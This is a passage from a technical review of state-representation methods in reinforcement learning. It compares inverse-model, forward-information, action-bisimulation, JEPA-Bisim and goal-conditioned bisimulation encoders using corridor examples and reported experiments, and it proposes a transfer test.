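Inverse information fails in a second example, with the same loss of return. Requiring the encoder to predict the immediate reward as well does not help, as the corridor shows. If the reward is in cell 2, an encoder can output the cell number modulo 3, except that it gives cells 2 and 5 different outputs. These outputs are enough to determine every action and every reward. But the encoder still merges cells 0 and 3, which both earn nothing, and the agent has to go right from cell 0 and left from cell 3.

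Rakelly and colleagues tested these results on a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it and trained a soft actor-critic agent on its output. With the inverse objective, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower return, and a decoder could not recover the fruit's position accurately. The agent cannot move the fruit, so the fruit's position does not help an inverse model predict the agent's actions. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. With the state-only objective, a decoder predicted whether the gripper was open only about as well as chance. The forward objective worked in both games.

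Adding ten coloured circles to the background, redrawn at every step, widened the gaps, and the inverse objective then failed in both games. A standard measure, the critic's average error, can easily miss the problem. When Rakelly and colleagues trained the critic to copy the optimal action values directly, this error was about the same for good and bad encoders, but policies based on the bad encoders still performed worse. They suggest that small errors in a few important states were enough to change the agent's behaviour.

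### The price of keeping every option open

Forward information is safe because it retains everything that can be predicted, including a looping video. Rakelly and colleagues animated the circles so that they bounced around the screen, and the forward objective still worked. But they warned that a network of limited size might represent the background instead of the fruit if the background were more complex. They also conjectured that no smaller representation would be enough for every task.

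The corridor example supports the conjecture. A later task might reward the agent for being in cell 5 while frame 41 of the video is showing, and an encoder that has discarded the frame cannot solve it. An encoder that must work for every possible reward therefore cannot filter out any predictable background. To allow filtering, someone has to choose a limited set of tasks.

Preserving forward information is not always enough when the reward depends on the action, a case the proof does not cover. The traffic light in the corridor changes at random at every step, so its present colour predicts nothing about the next state, and an encoder can drop it without losing forward information. But the agent still needs to see the light, because the fine depends on both the colour and the action. A real traffic light stays red for a while, so its colour helps predict the next state, and an encoder that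 preserves forward information would keep it.

### Action-bisimulation

A one-step inverse model has a further weakness as a criterion for control. It needs to represent a wall only when the agent is about to walk into it, although a wall ten steps away can already determine the best route. Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, extend the inverse model with the recursion from bisimulation. They first train a one-step encoder ψ to minimise

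average of −log f(a | ψ(s), ψ(s′)) + β · (‖ψ(s)‖₁ + ‖ψ(s′)‖₁)

where f is the inverse model and the second term, with weight β, discourages ψ from keeping more than it needs. Differences in ψ then take the place of differences in reward:

d(s, t) = (1 − c) · ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖₁ + c · average over a of W(d)(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a))

The average weights all actions equally and compares the same action in both states, so the distance does not depend on a policy. A second encoder, φ, learns to match this distance. As in DBC, a transition model predicts the next representations, and a slowly updated copy of φ supplies the targets.

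In the corridor, the recursion separates cells that the inverse model can wrongly merge. Let ψ output the cell number modulo 3, scaled so that different remainders are at distance 1, and let c be 0.9. Cells 0 and 3 have the same ψ, but a step left keeps the agent in cell 0 if it starts there and moves it from cell 3 to cell 2. Cells 0 and 2 have different values of ψ. Solving the equations for all pairs gives a distance of 0.39 between cells 0 and 3 and 0.35 between cells 1 and 4.

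The distance has a unique solution for any c below 1, but Rudolph and colleagues note that this holds even if ψ maps every state to zero. Every distance is then zero, so only the inverse model prevents total collapse. They also prove that the distance ignores features the agent cannot influence, provided these features evolve independently of the rest, the actions in the data are uniformly random and ψ keeps as little as possible. The distance therefore ignores the video, but it also ignores the traffic light, because red and green have the same ψ, as do all the states that follow.

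Rudolph and colleagues give another example of what ψ may lose. If a corner of the screen shows the agent's last action, the inverse model can predict the action from that corner and ignore everything else. The recursion cannot repair this, because the corner shows the same symbol after the same action in two different cells. ψ therefore encodes the next states identically, and the distance never depends on the agent's position.

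### Faster learning, similar final scores

The experiments used a 15-by-15 grid with random obstacles, a simulated point mass moving among obstacles with and without background video, and Habitat, a simulator built from scans of real buildings. The encoders were first trained on random behaviour without rewards. Agents then started from these encoders and continued training them with rewards, with five runs per method. Agents that started from the action-bisimulation encoder learned fastest, and their lead was largest with video. The table gives final scores without video, where higher is better.

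| Pretraining | Grid | Point mass | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-bisimulation | −14.3 | −30.8 | 0.775 |
| One-step inverse model | −12.6 | −29.7 | 0.772 |
| Multi-step inverse model | −49.4 | −127.9 | 0.737 |
| None | −14.5 | −128.4 | 0.728 |

The one-step model's final score was equal to or slightly higher than action-bisimulation's, so the recursion made learning faster but did not improve the final result. The multi-step model probably did badly because the data came from random actions. After several random steps, it is hard to infer an agent's first action from its position.

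Rudolph and colleagues also measured how much each representation changed when they added a single obstacle to the grid. The one-step encoder responded only to obstacles next to the agent. The action-bisimulation encoder also responded to more distant ones, but ignored those the agent could never reach because they were behind walls. This is direct evidence that the recursion captures control over longer distances. But with c close to 1, the learned distances could become unstable.

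The main weakness of a control-based criterion is that it does not train the encoder to represent a goal the agent cannot move. Rudolph and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by always placing the goal at the centre of the image. They also let rewards change the encoder after pretraining, so the agent may recover information that pretraining dropped. They expect the method to help little in tasks that need no planning ahead, such as the locomotion tasks that researchers usually use to test bisimulation.

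### Removing the reward and putting nothing in its place

JEPA-Bisim, the method of Toso and colleagues, drops the reward term without replacing it. A frozen image network, DINOv2, divides each picture into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A small trainable encoder reduces these to 32 numbers per patch. A transition model predicts the next representation, and the agent searches for a sequence of five actions that should bring it close to the representation of a goal picture. For two stored observations with representations wᵢ and wⱼ, the metric loss is

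(‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ − γ · ‖ŵᵢ′ − ŵⱼ′‖)²

where ŵ′ is the predicted next representation.

Toso and colleagues argue that future states alone give a meaningful notion of equivalence. Whether this is true depends on the ground distance, which is the distance between individual next states used to compare distributions over them. The paper's definition does not specify this distance, but its proof uses the bisimulation metric itself, so the diameter bound applies and every distance is zero.

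Their guarantee for planning is therefore empty. The guarantee is that two starting states with a small bisimulation distance have similar planning costs. If all distances are zero, this implies that every starting state has the same planning cost. The proof also assumes that the encoder's error is no larger than the distance between the states, so in that case it covers only an encoder that has collapsed completely.

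A fixed ground distance, such as the distance between the frozen features, would avoid the zero solution. But the same maze position has different features under different backgrounds, and the features still differ one step later, so this version would keep information about the background.

In practice, the variance penalty keeps the states apart, and its exemption for the first principal component probably accounts for much of the filtering. Two pictures that differ only in a fixed background are as far apart after one step as before. The same is true of two pictures that differ only in the agent's position, if the agent is away from walls and takes the same action in both. The metric loss therefore shrinks both differences at the same rate. The penalty protects the difference in position but not the difference in background, because the latter lies mostly along the exempt first component.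 Toso and colleagues also changed the backgrounds only in the tests, so during training the metric loss did not compare pictures of the same position against different backgrounds.

JEPA-Bisim's results are still good. In the PointMaze task, the visual changes raised its average success by 3.1 per cent, or about one extra success in 50 episodes, while DINO-WM had about nine fewer successes. Training DINO-WM with randomly coloured backgrounds reduced its drop in success from 21.5 to 7.8 per cent, so ordinary data augmentation is a strong competitor.

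In PushT, a block-pushing task, JEPA-Bisim succeeded less often than DINO-WM on the familiar background but more often after the visual changes. Its average success rate was about 0.33, compared with 0.25 for DINO-WM.

Much of this robustness depends on the frozen network. Toso and colleagues did not report a version with the variance penalty and self-prediction but no metric loss, so bisimulation's contribution is unknown. They justify dropping the reward partly by showing that a reward predictor's error fell to almost zero early in training. The error would also fall this way if nearly all the rewards were equal, so a low error does not show that rewards carry no useful information.

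### Goals as a middle course

An encoder can also learn from many goals instead of one reward. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define the distance between pairs, each made up of a state and a goal. The agent earns 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. For a policy π that takes the goal as an input, the distance is

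d((s, g), (t, h)) = |R^π(s, g) − R^π(t, h)| + γ · W(d)(next pairs)

where the goals g and h stay fixed while the states change. One encoder, φ(s, g), learns this distance. Another, ψ, takes a single observation and learns to satisfy

ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g) − φ(g, g)

This makes analogies possible. The agent sees a start image and a goal image from another scene and has to make the same change in its own. For example, the images might show a drawer of a different colour, first open and then closed.

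If every state can be a goal, the two encoders together are sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state. As with forward information, this generality means keeping details that a particular reward may not need. The designer decides what is relevant by choosing the goals. If the goals include every combination of cell and video frame, the encoder has to keep the video. If the goals are only the six cells, it can drop the video but will still distinguish all the cells, wherever the reward later appears.

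Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with drawers and a button, using 50,000 recorded steps from a noisy expert. The table gives success rates (%) over five runs.

| Method | Drawer | Drawer, video | Drawer and button | Drawer and button, video | Analogy | Analogy, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned bisimulation | 53 | 45 | 44 | 32 | 40 | 30 |
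| DBC applied to pairs | 27 | 26 | 36 | 26 | – | – |
| Image reconstruction | 46 | 26 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 11 |

It scored best of the nine methods tested in every setting except the drawer and button tasks without video. Its advantage over DBC suggests that the single-observation encoder helps with unfamiliar scenes, since the DBC version used only the encoder for pairs.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the similarity of two tasks depends on how many steps they take. In the corridor, going from cell 2 to cell 3 and going from cell 3 to cell 2 both take one step, so an agent that always takes the shortest route earns the same rewards in both. The distance between these two tasks is therefore zero, and φ gives them the same vector. The equation for ψ then requires ψ(3) − ψ(2) to equal ψ(2) − ψ(3), which is possible only if the two cells share a representation. But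 φ must also distinguish being at the goal from being one step away, so no pair of encoders can satisfy both conditions exactly.

### Comparing actions instead of rewards

*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) replaces the reward gap with the difference between the actions. Going right is then far from going left, but going right from cell 0 can be close to going right from cell 2. The method uses this distance to build a map of the maze in which similar movements point in similar directions. A second bisimulation distance compares how the same action moves the agent across the map from two different states. The agent then learns skills, such as walking in one direction, from a representation based on this second distance.

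Training used recordings from a single maze layout and testing used new layouts, with a point or a four-legged robot as the agent. When a new controller learned to choose among the skills in each new maze, the average success rate was 82.9 per cent, compared with 52.3 for HILP, which learns skills from the number of steps between states. With no further learning, only a search over states sampled from the new maze, the rate was 52.2 per cent, compared with 45.6 for the best alternative. On the point agent alone, two simpler methods did much better.

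In one task with a four-legged agent, Abbasfar and colleagues replaced their map with the 2022 representation, which compares rewards. Success on new layouts fell from 83.9 per cent to zero, and success on new goals in the familiar maze was also zero. This is strong evidence that comparing actions matters for their skills, but it doesn't overturn the robot-arm results, which came from a different kind of agent.

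The design also avoids the need for a single criterion for the whole agent. Only the skills use the filtered representation. The controller that selects them receives the full state, so it could still respond to a traffic light if one mattered. Abbasfar and colleagues tested the design only in mazes, without distracting images or rewards that depend on anything outside the agent's control, so nobody has yet shown that this works.

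### A transfer test that could decide

A direct test would train four encoders on the same images and then change the task. The scene would contain a lamp the agent can switch on and off, a traffic light it cannot influence and a looping video. In the first task, reward would not depend on any of the three. One encoder would learn from a reward-based metric loss, one from action-bisimulation, one from forward information and one from goals that specify only the agent's position.

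New agents would then learn three further tasks using each encoder. One would give reward only while the lamp is on, one would penalise the agent for crossing on red, and one would repeat the first task with a new video. The agents should learn each task once with the encoder frozen and once with it free to change. Researchers should compare their results with those of an agent that receives the true state and one that learns from images from scratch. The traffic light should stay the same colour for several steps, so that encoding its colour helps forward prediction.

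If the encoders are frozen, the theory predicts that the reward-based encoder will fail on both the lamp and the light, because no fines occurred during its training. Action-bisimulation should keep the lamp but lose the light. Forward information should keep both but may struggle with the new video. The goal-based encoder should drop all three unless the designer adds the lamp or the light to the goals.

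The runs in which the encoder can change would show how much the choice between reward and control matters. If an agent recovers the traffic light after a few fines, either criterion is acceptable wherever mistakes do little harm. If recovery takes as long as learning from scratch, or if crossing on red even once does too much harm, the encoder has to keep the light before any reward depends on it, even if that means keeping some of the video.
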